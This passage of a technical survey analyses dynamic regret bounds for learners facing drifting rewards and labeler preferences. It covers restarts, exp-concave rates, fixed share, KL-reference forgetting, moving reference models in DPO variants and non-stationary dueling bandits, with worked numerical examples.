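T/√B + B·V_T.

Longer blocks reduce the regret from learning but increase the regret from staleness. The two terms are equal when B = (T/V_T)^(2/3), and each is then T^(2/3)·V_T^(1/3). For a million rounds with V_T = 10, the best block length is about 2,150 rounds and the regret is about 21,500. With V_T = 10,000, the best length falls to about 22 rounds and the regret rises to about 215,000.

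Besbes and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate for general convex losses with noisy feedback. In outline, an adversary divides the rounds into blocks of length B and, in each block, secretly makes one of two responses better by about 1/√B. The learner cannot reliably detect so small a gap from B noisy observations, so it loses about T/√B in total. Each block uses about 1/√B of the adversary's variation budget, and the budget covers all T rounds if B is again (T/V_T)^(2/3).

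Nearly all of this regret comes from noise. Jadbabaie and colleagues point out that a learner with exact and complete feedback can play whatever was best in the previous round. By the same reasoning as for staleness, its regret is at most about 2V_T, which is 20 instead of 21,500 in the example with V_T = 10. A learner with noisy labels has to average many of them, and by the time it has enough, the oldest are out of date.

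Dividing the restart bound by T gives an average regret of (V_T/T)^(1/3) per round. This shrinks to zero only if V_T = o(T), meaning that V_T grows more slowly than T. Besbes and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary for any algorithm, because worst-case regret grows in proportion to T whenever V_T does. Labelers whose opinions drift at a steady pace violate the condition. If V_T is 1% of T, the bound stays at about 0.22 per round however long training goes on. The developer can still lower the average by collecting more feedback while opinions change by the same amount, but because of the cube root, cutting it by a factor of 10 takes a thousand times as many labels.

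The restart argument also holds against an adaptive adversary, as long as the total variation stays within the budget. But the numbers so far leave out the size of the problem. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, where the weights drift and P_T is their path length. The available options can differ from round to round, which a language model needs because each prompt calls for different responses. The paper improves the earlier rate for this setting from T^(3/4)·P_T^(1/4) to T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3), but its bound also contains a factor of d^(5/6), which is about 46 for 100 features. With a million rounds and P_T = 10, the bound is then about a million before constants. A bound that large is of no use, because a learner can't lose more than 1 per round when rewards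 lie between 0 and 1.

### Faster rates for curved losses

The logarithmic regret of KL-penalized learning came from a loss that is quadratic in the error, and the same property should make change cheaper to follow. The restart argument gives a rough estimate. Leaving out logarithms and the number of options, each block now costs about 1/β for learning, or T/(βB) in total. If the change is spread evenly, the reward drifts by about B·V_T/T within a block. The loss from acting on a reward that is out of date by that amount is about its square divided by β. Over T rounds, the bound becomes

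T/(βB) + B²·V_T²/(βT).

The best block length is still (T/V_T)^(2/3), but the total is now T^(1/3)·V_T^(2/3)/β. For a million rounds with V_T = 10 and β = 0.1, the total is about 4,600 instead of 21,500.

This estimate is only a heuristic, and one of its weak points is the assumption of even change. If the same variation comes as a few large jumps, each jump can spoil most of a block, and staleness may cost as much as B·V_T. With fixed blocks, the balance is then at √(V_T·T), ignoring β. Besbes and colleagues proved that this is the best possible rate for strongly convex losses with noisy gradients when V_T measures the change. (A gradient is the slope of the loss at the learner's choice.)

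The faster rate does hold for curved losses if path length measures the change. In *Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, Baby and Wang (2021) proved a bound of order T^(1/3)·P_T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that is not given P_T. A loss ℓ is exp-concave if exp(−αℓ) is concave for some positive α. Roughly, the loss must curve upwards in every direction in which it slopes, but it may be flat in others.

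Wang and colleagues later found a short proof of this kind of bound. They start from a learner whose regret rises by only a logarithmic amount each time the comparator switches. They then replace the moving comparator with an approximation that stays fixed until the two are a distance ε apart. The approximation switches at most P_T/ε times, and its error adds at most about ε of regret per round. The total is therefore about P_T/ε + T·ε, and the best ε gives only √(T·P_T).

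The improvement comes from choosing the stand-in at random, so that in every round it equals the true comparator on average. For a comparator that moves along a line, one can shift a grid with spacing ε by a random amount at the start, then round each position to the grid. The rounding errors average to zero, so only the curvature of the loss adds to the regret, by about ε² per round. The total becomes P_T/ε + T·ε², and the best ε gives T^(1/3)·P_T^(2/3). The learner never has to construct the stand-in, which is used only in the proof.

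The table compares these rates for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of dimensions.

| Losses and feedback | Rate | Regret if the change is 10 | Regret if the change is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, noisy gradients | T^(2/3)·V_T^(1/3) | 21,500 | 215,000 |
| Strongly convex, noisy gradients | √(V_T·T) | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| Convex, full information | √(T·(1 + P_T)) | 3,300 | 100,000 |
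| Exp-concave, full information | T^(1/3)·P_T^(2/3) | 460 | 46,000 |

The rows use different measures, so the smallest number is not always the best guarantee for a given problem. *Dynamic Regret for Strongly Adaptive Methods and Optimality of Online KRR* (2021) gives a rate of √(d·T·V_T) for exp-concave losses in d dimensions. The two rates for exp-concave losses are compatible because a curved loss can change by as little as δ² while its minimum moves by δ, so V_T can be small even when the path is long.

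This cannot happen with a KL-penalized objective if the penalty stays fixed and only the reward changes. When no reward changes by more than δ, the probabilities in π*_t change by at most δ/β in total. The path length is then at most V_T/β, so the fast rate is more plausible for this problem than the result for general strongly convex losses suggests.

### Which theorems cover the KL penalty

The KL-penalized loss is exp-concave, at least among policies that keep every probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model's. For rewards between 0 and 1, its exp-concavity parameter α is at least β/4. The theorems for exp-concave losses could therefore apply to a learner that received a rating of every possible response in every round. The ratings could be noisy as long as their errors were unbiased, because the reward enters the objective linearly and such errors cancel on average.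 The main obstacle to applying the theorems is the limited feedback, since real labelers judge only two responses at a time.

The number of dimensions, d, also matters, and for K unrelated responses it is K − 1. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, settled how the regret depends on d. The leading term is d^(1/3)·T^(1/3)·P_T^(2/3), and no algorithm can avoid the factor of d^(1/3) once T is at least of order d² and P_T is not too large. Earlier bounds had a factor of d^(2/3) or worse. Colombo, an AI system at Peking University, did nearly all of the research. The paper's learner also always picks from the allowed set, while Baby and Wang's may pick outside it. A language model has to pick from the allowed set because its choice must be a valid set of probabilities.

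*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites, reuse learned skills after a site changes. It also includes a theorem that deals directly with a KL penalty, changing rewards and partial feedback. The theorem applies to an idealized learner that estimates rewards from a sliding window of recent rounds, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and deploys the best KL-regularized policy for the result. Regret is measured against the regularized optimum for each round, as in the definition of π*_t above. It is of order T^(2/3)·(V_T + 1)^(1/3), where T counts attempts at a task and V_T includes changes in how the site responds to actions.

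This is the same slow rate as without a penalty. The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations, a reference policy that gives every action at least some fixed probability, numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and a window length chosen with knowledge of V_T. In the simplest case, where each task is a single choice among A actions, the bound contains a factor of A^(1/3). With 1,000 actions, a million rounds and V_T = 10, the bound is about 220,000 before constants and logarithms. With 100,000 actions, it exceeds a million and is useless. Chen and colleagues' experiments used a more practical method that reranks candidate actions, so they don't test the theorem.

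For partial feedback, the rate of T^(1/3)·V_T^(2/3) is therefore still supported only by the heuristic. Hu and colleagues' proof suggests a possible way to prove it. They treat drift within a block as model error and use a learner whose regret over n rounds is about √n + n·ε when the model is wrong by at most ε. A fast rate under a KL penalty would need a learner with regret of about log n + n·ε², but the logarithmic bounds for fixed preferences all assume that the model is exactly right.

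Even if the heuristic is correct, a weak penalty gives no advantage. With K options, the same calculation gives regret of K^(2/3)·T^(1/3)·V_T^(2/3)/β, compared with K^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·V_T^(1/3) for an ordinary learner that restarts. The fast rate is better only if the penalty strength β exceeds about (K·V_T/T)^(1/3). For four options, a million rounds and V_T = 10, the threshold is 0.034. With fixed preferences it is only about 0.002, so the logarithmic theory helps for a smaller range of penalties when preferences change.

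### Not knowing how much will change

A developer who plans restarts in advance has to guess V_T, and a bad guess can lead to much higher regret. Suppose the developer expects V_T = 10 over a million rounds and restarts every 2,150 rounds. If V_T turns out to be 1,000, the bound on staleness alone is more than two million, so it guarantees nothing. The right block length would have been 100, which gives regret of about 100,000. A developer who restarts every 100 rounds when V_T is really 10 also has regret of about 100,000, nearly five times more than necessary.

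With full information, the learner can measure the variation as it goes and adjust, as in the algorithm by Jadbabaie and colleagues. With bandit feedback, the feedback is too limited for it to measure the variation. One remedy, Bandit-over-Bandit, uses a second bandit algorithm to learn which block length works best. This adds about T^(3/4) to the regret. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000, which is more than the regret from tracking the change whenever V_T is below about 32.

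Wei and Luo found a better method in 2021, which Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, explains and extends. The learner runs one long copy of a standard algorithm and, at random times, interrupts it with fresh copies that run for shorter periods. The algorithm has to produce an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. The learner restarts everything if either of two things happens:

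- A fresh copy earns clearly more than the optimistic estimate, which means that some option has improved.
- Rewards fall clearly below the estimates, which means that the options in use have got worse.

The short copies catch large changes quickly, and the longer ones catch small changes that take more data to detect. The method reaches the rate T^(2/3)·V_T^(1/3) even when V_T is unknown. Wei and Luo covered several bandit problems, and Wang added problems in which the learner picks a point from a continuous range and the reward is smooth and strongly concave. But as Hu and colleagues note, the version for linear rewards assumes the same options in every round. Their own result allows the options to vary but requires P_T to be known, and they suggest Bandit-over-Bandit when it isn't.

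Detecting change is hard because an option the learner has abandoned can improve without affecting anything the learner observes. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this is true even if rewards contain no noise. Suppose one option is best at first, n others are worse by g, and at some unknown time one of those n may become better than the rest by g. The learner loses g each time it checks a worse option. If it is willing to lose r in total over T rounds when nothing changes, it can make r/g checks, so it checks each option about once every g·n·T/r rounds. An improvement goes unnoticed for about that long, and the learner loses g per round until it notices, or about g²·n·T/r in total.

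Zhang's exact result, up to constants, adds a term of g·√(nT) and a correction for small r. For five options, g = 0.5 and a million rounds, it gives:

| Regret allowed if nothing changes | Regret if one option improves |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 |

No single policy can therefore match what a learner could achieve if it knew the amount of change in advance. Zhang proved that, with noiseless rewards and A options, any policy must do worse than that by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4) in some case, which is about 21 here. This doesn't contradict Wei and Luo's result, because noisy rewards lead to regret of about √(AT) even in a problem that never changes, and frequent checks add relatively little to that. The trade-off is severe for learners that aim at very low regret in a stable world. Zhang leaves open the best way to schedule checks when there is a little noise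 and the amount of change is unknown.

These results concern ordinary regret. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy itself sometimes gives worse responses, and regularized regret doesn't count this as a loss, so the learner can check some of those responses without adding regret. But these checks are rare when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, a response that seems worse by 1 may come up only about once in 22,000 rounds. An improvement in that response could go unnoticed for most of that time, unless the learner also samples from the reference model, as in the greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues.

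## Which regularizers can follow a change

A restart makes a learner forget everything at once. Some regularizers make it forget gradually, and others don't make it forget at all. A regularizer here is any term that keeps a policy close to another policy.

The KL penalty in J is part of the objective, so it changes which policy is best however long training lasts. A proximal term, which is part of the update, penalizes distance from the current policy π_t. This limits how far the policy moves in one round but doesn't change where it settles if rewards stay the same. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that classical proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard training algorithm for RLHF, typically measured distance from the previous policy, while alignment practice almost always measures it from the initial fine-tuned model. A training run can include both terms.

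To compare regularizers, suppose response *a* has a reward of 1 and response *b* a reward of 0 for 500 rounds, then the rewards swap for another 500. The learner starts with equal probability on each response, sees both rewards after each round, and uses a step size of α = 0.1.

### Lazy and agile updates

Online learning has two main families of regularized algorithms. Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) stores the total of all past rewards and picks the policy that does best on that total, minus a regularizer R:

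π_(t+1) = the π that maximizes Σ⟨r_s, π⟩ − R(π)/α, with the sum running from s = 1 to t.

Here ⟨r_s, π⟩ is the expected reward of π under round s's rewards. Mirror descent uses only the newest rewards and a proximal term:

π_(t+1) = the π that maximizes ⟨r_t, π⟩ − D(π, π_t)/α.

D is a measure of distance derived from R, known as a Bregman divergence.

The difference matters when a policy reaches the edge of the allowed range. Let p be the probability of *a*, and let R be half the squared distance of p from 1/2. FTRL then computes 1/2 plus 0.1 times *a*'s total lead, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. After 500 rounds the unclipped value is 50.5. The rewards then swap, but FTRL still gives *a* a probability of 1 for the next 495 rounds, because the unclipped value first has to fall back to 1. It reaches even odds 500 rounds after the swap. Mirror descent clips p itself in every round,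 so p starts falling from 1 immediately and reaches even odds after five rounds.

Theorists call FTRL lazy because it applies the limits only to its output, not to its stored total. They call mirror descent greedy or agile.

Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2022), in *Parameter-free Mirror Descent*, proved that no choice of regularizer lets a learner follow a change if it relies on the plain sum of past gradients. Their learner picks a number between −1 and 1, always with the opposite sign to the sum, and at least as far from zero when the sum is larger in magnitude. If the losses reverse halfway, its dynamic regret is at least T/2, even though the benchmark changes only once. This is because the sum doesn't change sign before the end, so the learner favors the old answer throughout the second half. In the example with two responses, where a wrong choice adds a loss of 1 instead of 2, the theorem gives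 a regret of at least 250.

That result seemed to rule out FTRL for changing environments. *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader* (Mhaisen and Iosifidis, 2025) showed that the lazy handling of limits is not the cause. Its regret bound multiplies every move of the comparator by the size of the stored history. If that history is an ordinary total, its size can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so a single switch late in training can add an amount of order T to the bound.

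Their remedy is to prune the history. Whenever the uncut choice falls outside the allowed set, the learner replaces its stored history with a smaller one that leads to the same choice. In the example, it would trim the stored number to 1 each time it rose above 1, and would then respond to the swap as quickly as mirror descent does. The learner can also wait several rounds before pruning, which gives a range of algorithms between lazy and agile.

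With pruning, FTRL has dynamic regret of order √((1 + P_T)·T) if the path length P_T is known in advance, the best possible rate for convex losses. Otherwise, the bound is of order (1 + P_T)·√T. Mhaisen and Iosifidis also let the learner use predictions of the next loss, and the regret falls to zero if the predictions are perfect. Their proofs cover squared-distance regularizers.

### Entropy and fixed share

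Policies for language models usually call for a different regularizer. If R is negative entropy, D is the KL divergence, and FTRL and mirror descent become the same algorithm when they start from even odds. Both give exponential weights:

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(α·r_t(y)).

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. This update keeps every probability above zero, so the policy never reaches an edge and pruning never starts. The policy itself stores the whole history, because the log-odds of *a* against *b* are always α times *a*'s total lead.

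In the example, the log-odds reach 50 after 500 rounds, and the learner needs another 500 to bring them back to zero. Its dynamic regret is about 500 for every α, because a larger step saves some regret while the learner first comes to favour *a* but adds the same amount after the swap.

*Online Convex Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (Hall and Willett, 2013) proves a general bound for mirror descent with moving targets, of order √T·(1 + path length). The proof assumes an upper limit on the distance D between any two allowed choices, and entropy violates this assumption. When the rewards swap, the KL divergence from "always *b*" to the learner's policy is 50, and it would have been 5,000 if the rewards had first stayed stable for 50,000 rounds.

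An old remedy called fixed share puts a floor under every probability. After each exponential-weights step, the learner sets aside a small share s of the total probability and divides it equally among all K options. In the form given by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, the update is

π_(t+1)(y) = (1 − s)·π̃(y) + s/K,

where π̃ is the policy after the exponential-weights step. With a share of 0.001, *b* keeps a probability of about 0.5% during the first half. That small reserve is enough for a quick recovery:

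| Method | Rounds from the swap to even odds | Rounds to 90% for *b* | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 500 | 522 | 500 |
| Fixed share, s = 0.001 | 46 | 69 | about 60 |

The exponential-weights learner would reach 90% only if the second half lasted longer than 500 rounds. The theorem of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues guarantees regret of at most 105 for fixed share with these settings. About 76 of that comes from the term for the single switch, ln(K/s)/α.

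*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes the original version of fixed share, which divides the share among the K − 1 other options, and a variant that moves the policy to the nearest one that gives every option at least a minimum probability. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that sharing and the minimum have nearly the same guarantee. The minimum works for the same reason as pruning. It sets a limit that the policy can reach, and the learner discards any history that would push the policy past that limit. With a minimum of 0.0005, the learner reaches even odds 76 rounds after the swap. A lazy version that applied the minimum only to its output would still take 500 rounds.

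For a language model, sharing probability in proportion to the reference model's probabilities is more natural. The model cannot share equally among all possible texts, since nearly all of them are gibberish. With s = 0.001, a response with a reference probability of one in a million would have a floor of one in a billion. At α = 0.1, it would need about 200 rounds to grow from there to a substantial probability.

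### Forgetting through a reference penalty

A KL penalty can also make a learner forget, provided the update includes a proximal term as well. Suppose that in each round the learner maximizes

⟨r_t, π⟩ − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/α)·KL(π‖π_t).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every response y, because the probabilities have to add up to one. Multiplying that condition by α and collecting terms gives

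(1 + αβ)·log π(y) = log π_t(y) + αβ·log π_ref(y) + α·r_t(y) + a constant.

The new policy is therefore

π_(t+1) ∝ π_ref^(αβ/(1+αβ)) · π_t^(1/(1+αβ)) · exp(α·r_t/(1+αβ)).

If β is zero, this is exponential weights. If α is very large, the current policy drops out, and the update gives the closed-form optimum π* for the newest rewards alone. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) points out that between these extremes, the new policy interpolates between the current policy and that optimum on a logarithmic scale. The optimum gets a weight of αβ/(1 + αβ).

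Each round also multiplies the effect of all earlier rewards by γ = 1/(1 + αβ). For a learner that starts at π_ref, repeated substitution gives

log(π_(t+1)/π_ref) = (1/β)·(1 − γ)·(r_t + γ·r_(t−1) + γ²·r_(t−2) + …) + a constant.

This is the formula for the KL-regularized optimum, with an exponentially weighted average of past rewards in place of a single reward function. Once training has run for a while, the weighted average age of those rewards is 1 + 1/(αβ) rounds, or 21 rounds with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. After the swap in the example, this learner takes only about 14 rounds to return to even odds, and it would take no more than that even if the first phase had lasted 10,000 rounds.

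In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) studied this update as magnetic mirror descent, with the reference policy as the "magnet", and developed it for two-player zero-sum games. If the game is fixed and the step is small enough, their bound on the distance to the regularized solution shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + αβ) per round. The learner discounts old rewards by the same factor.

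Nash-MD, an algorithm for training on general preferences, already uses a similar update. It takes each step from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*). In the notation used here, the reference model has weight αβ in this mixture, so the memory is again about 1/(αβ) rounds.

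The KL penalty does not cause forgetting by itself. If the usual refit on all past comparisons amounts to an average of all past rewards, the resulting policy maximizes

Σ⟨r_s, π⟩ − t·β·KL(π‖π_ref).

This is FTRL with a regularizer that strengthens over time. In the example, it needs 500 rounds after the swap to reverse the ranking, whatever the value of β. Developers would benefit from the forgetting update only if they took a limited step from the current policy in each round, using only recent labels.

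### Choosing how fast to forget

A short memory increases the loss from noisy labels. Suppose the errors in each round's rewards are independent and have variance v. The weighted average then has an error variance of about αβv/2. As shown earlier, a small reward error causes a loss equal to its variance divided by 2β, so the loss from noise is at most about αv/4 per round and doubles when the step size doubles.

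A long memory costs more when preferences drift. If rewards change by δ per round, the average is out of date by about δ/(αβ), which costs at most about δ²/(2α²β³) per round. The sum of the two costs is smallest at

α = (4δ²/v)^(1/3)/β.

Over T rounds, with V_T = δT, the total regret at this step size is of order T^(1/3)·V_T^(2/3)/β, ignoring v. The heuristic for restarting a KL-regularized learner gives the same rate, but here the learner never restarts. For a million rounds with V_T = 10, β = 0.1 and v = 0.25, the best α is about 0.012, and the average age of the rewards is about 860 rounds. Like the restart estimate, the calculation assumes steady drift and small errors. It also assumes full information, with noise.

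### A benchmark that follows people less

A larger β shortens the memory and lowers the dynamic regret against the regularized optimum, but at most part of that drop comes from following changing preferences better. The rest occurs because a stronger penalty keeps the benchmark, π*_t, closer to the reference model, so the benchmark moves less when people change their minds.

The following table shows the results of applying the forgetting update to the example, with α = 0.1 throughout and a reference model that gives the two responses equal probability. The last two columns show dynamic regret, measured first in reward minus the penalty and then in reward alone.

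| β | Memory, 1 + 1/(αβ) | Rounds from the swap to even odds | Preferred response under π*_t | Regularized dynamic regret | Ordinary dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 500 | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 501 | 245 | nearly 100% | 252 | 253 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 69 | nearly 100% | 74 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 14 | 88% | 11 | 140 |
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 73% | 3 | 276 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 55% | 0.2 | 451 |

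As β increases to 0.1, both kinds of regret fall because the learner gives people what they want sooner. Beyond 0.1, regularized regret keeps falling while ordinary regret rises. At β = 0.5, the benchmark gives the wrong response 12% of the time, which accounts for 119 of the 140 units of lost reward. At β = 5, the learner has almost no regularized regret because neither it nor the benchmark responds much to anyone's preferences.

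A developer can instead shorten the memory without weakening the benchmark by raising α. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the memory is 21 rounds, the same as with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Compared with that second setting, the regularized regret is slightly higher (about 16 rather than 11), but the ordinary regret is much lower (17 rather than 140). The example has no noise, so it doesn't show the drawback of a larger step, but it does show that a low dynamic regret is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports β and the reward lost by regularizing the benchmark.

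### Moving the reference model

Some developers let the reference model follow the policy. Many of their experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Standard DPO keeps the reference fixed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this makes the penalty grow as the policy improves, which can eventually stop progress. A variant called TR-DPO periodically moves the reference part of the way towards the current policy.

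A moving reference reduces the reward lost to the penalty, but it also makes the policy forget old feedback more slowly. If the update uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, and the reference's log-probabilities move 0.5% of the way to the policy's in each round, the policy gives *a* a probability of 99.8% by the end of the first half, compared with 88% under a fixed reference. After the swap, it needs about 319 rounds to return to even odds instead of 14, because the reference has moved towards the old preference and now pulls the policy back towards it. The delay grows with the length of the stable period, as it does for exponential weights. If the reference moved all the way to the current policy in every round, the update would be exponential weights with a slightly smaller step.

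Most experiments with moving references used tasks that stay the same, so they could not reveal this problem. *TUR-DPO* (2026) compares a fixed reference with a moving average that retains 99.5% of its old value at each update. The moving reference raised the score from 62.4% to 62.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 44.7% to 45.1% on open-ended question answering. It also slightly improved calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The 0.4-point gains are small, so they are weak evidence even about fixed tasks.

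*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) reported larger gains after replacing the fixed reference with a moving average of the model's weights and changing how training estimates the KL divergence. Together, these changes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA. The right answers in these tests don't change over time, so a reference shaped by old rewards does no harm.

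Zhang and Ba also derived a condition for stable training. The product of the step size, the penalty strength and the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix must be less than 1 + η, where η is the share of the old reference that each update retains. The Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the policy is to its weights. Training also avoids oscillation if the product is at most η. The derivation assumes that the gradient barely changes over many steps, which fails when preferences reverse.

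A moving reference can also deteriorate along with the policy it is supposed to restrain. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an image generator whose developers updated its reference every 32 training steps. As the reference drifted, it began to lose its ability to generate images, so it no longer provided useful regularization and the model in training degenerated too. The paper suggests keeping the initial model as a second, fixed reference. In the update above, this would also restore the forgetting, since it would limit how far the log-odds could grow.

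Little theory covers references that change during training. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on a game-playing system, reports no known convergence results for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet switches or the penalty weakens over time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues went further and dropped the reference penalty. Their algorithm, ONPO, keeps only proximal terms. They argue that the penalty is unnecessary because each update already keeps the policy close to earlier ones. But small steps can add up to a large distance, and without a fixed reference the learner doesn't discount old feedback. ONPO also adds a different kind of optimism from the bonuses in KL-UCB. Before each round, it takes an extra step that assumes the next rewards will equal the last ones. For fixed preferences, this improves the bound on the distance from a Nash equilibrium from order 1/√T to order 1/T. In the example with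 two responses, the extra step would save one round out of 500.

ONPO did well in experiments with fixed preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, a Mistral model trained with ONPO won 42.8% of comparisons, against 35.3% for the strongest rival method. With a Llama model, the figures were 48.6% and 44.2%. A single preference model supplied the training labels throughout, so the experiments did not test how ONPO would respond to a change.

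In *ATLAS*, Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing drift. They trained a small language model to write programs, using preferences derived from automatic scores. Their method replaces the reference only if a candidate scores sufficiently better and its estimated KL divergence from the old reference stays within a limit. One of the four test problems is a simulated bandit whose rewards drift continuously. This tests whether the model can write programs that cope with drift, not how training responds when people change their minds. None of these experiments used human labelers whose preferences changed.

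Jeon and colleagues also give a dynamic regret bound for an idealized version of their method, which learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons within a sliding window. If the learner knows V_T and sets the window accordingly, the bound is of order T^(2/3)·V_T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. The theorem omits the method's rule for accepting a new reference. This rate requires some limit on the reference, even with a sliding window. If the latest policy became the reference in every round, the old preference would accumulate in the reference as it does under exponential weights, and a single reversal could cause regret proportional to T.

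## Labelers whose preferences drift

The Bradley–Terry model can describe changing preferences if its reward depends on the round. Suppose each response y to a prompt x has a vector φ(x, y) of d known features, such as its length and its level of caution, and the reward in round t is the weighted sum φ(x, y)ᵀθ_t. The weights θ_t represent how much labelers care about each feature in that round. They prefer response *a* to response *b* with probability

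P_t(a beats b) = σ((φ(x, a) − φ(x, b))ᵀθ_t).

This is a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, a type statisticians have used for sports teams whose strength changes over time. The total drift is the path length of the weights.

Large changes in θ_t can have almost no effect on the labels. If a response's lead in reward grows from 0 to 1, its win probability rises from 50% to 73%, but if the lead grows from 5 to 6, the probability rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Small changes in θ_t can't have a large effect on the labels, because the win probability changes by at most a quarter as much as the lead.

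### Why labels change

Labels can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one group of labelers prefers brief answers by a margin of 2, and another prefers detailed answers by the same margin. If the first group's share of the labeling rises from 30% to 70%, brief answers go from winning 35% of comparisons to 65%. A single θ_t fitted to all the labels would change substantially, although each group's weights stayed the same. A developer who knows which group each label came from can reweight the groups and keep the old data.

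New instructions to labelers can have a similar effect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Guidelines that specify which meaning to use will change many labels as soon as they take effect. The developer knows that date, so it doesn't need to detect the change.

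Noise does not change θ_t. Labelers who prefer *a* by a margin of 1 still choose *b* 27% of the time, and the remedy is to use more labels, including old ones. Fatigue is harder to classify, because a tired labeler who answers more randomly behaves as if θ_t had shrunk towards zero, which increases the path length but leaves the best response unchanged.

| Cause | Effect in the model | Suitable measure of change |
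|---|---|---|
| Labelers gradually change their minds | θ_t moves a little each round | Path length of θ_t |
| The mix of labelers changes | Win probabilities move, though each group's weights do not | Variation V_T of the win probabilities |
| The developer issues new instructions | θ_t jumps on a known date | Number of switches S |
| Labelers become tired | θ_t shrinks | Number of times the best response changes |
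| Labelers answer inconsistently | None | None, since this is variance |

### Duels with changing odds

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, studied K options whose chances against each other may change every round. P_t(i, j) is the probability that option i beats option j in round t, and it need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learner picks options a_t and b_t, sees which one wins, and incurs a regret of

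½·(P_t(i*_t, a_t) + P_t(i*_t, b_t) − 1),

where i*_t is the best option for that round. This is the average margin by which i*_t would beat the two chosen options, and it is never more than 1/2.

One algorithm for drifting preferences runs two copies of the bandit algorithm EXP3 against each other. Each copy picks one of the two options and receives a reward of 1 if its option wins. Each copy's rewards depend on the other's choices, but EXP3 can handle this because it works in adversarial environments. The two rewards add up to 1, so the average of the copies' regrets equals the regret of the pair. To track changes in preferences, each copy also includes a step much like fixed share in its updates.

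With K options and T rounds, the dynamic regret is of order √(SKT) if the preferences switch S times, or V_T^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) if the win probabilities vary by a total of V_T, up to logarithmic factors. Saha and Gupta proved that no algorithm can improve on either rate. Learning from comparisons is therefore no slower, in terms of K and T, than learning from numerical rewards. With 10 options, a million rounds and V_T = 10, the second rate gives a regret of about 46,000, out of a maximum of 500,000.

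Both bounds hold only if the learner knows the amount of change in advance. With 100 switches, the first bound is about 32,000. If the learner doesn't know the number of switches, S, the bound weakens to S·√(KT), or about 316,000.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removed this requirement for problems that have a Condorcet winner in every round, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. The algorithm keeps a list of candidates and compares random pairs from it. It drops a candidate once its estimated losses against some rival are too large for noise to explain. Much like Wei and Luo's method, it brings back dropped options at random times, and it restarts when no candidates remain.

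ANACONDA's regret grows like √(S_CW·T), where S_CW counts only changes of the Condorcet winner and can be far smaller than S. In one of Kleine Buening and Saha's examples, option 1 beats each of the other two options 55% of the time. Option 2 always beats option 3 in odd rounds and always loses to it in even rounds. The win probabilities change every round, but option 1 is always the Condorcet winner, so S_CW is zero.

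The algorithm has to estimate the result of every pair, so its bound has a factor of K instead of √K. With the same 10 options, a million rounds and 100 switches, the bound is about 100,000 if every switch changes the winner and 20,000 if only four do.

### Changes too small to matter

A change of winner may matter little if the new winner leads by a tiny margin or soon loses its lead. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore also count significant switches. With K options, an option has significant regret if its total shortfall over some stretch of n rounds reaches √(Kn). For 10 options and 1,000 rounds, this is 100, or an average margin of 10 percentage points. A significant switch happens only once every option has had significant regret since the last significant switch, so until then at least one option has remained safe to use throughout.

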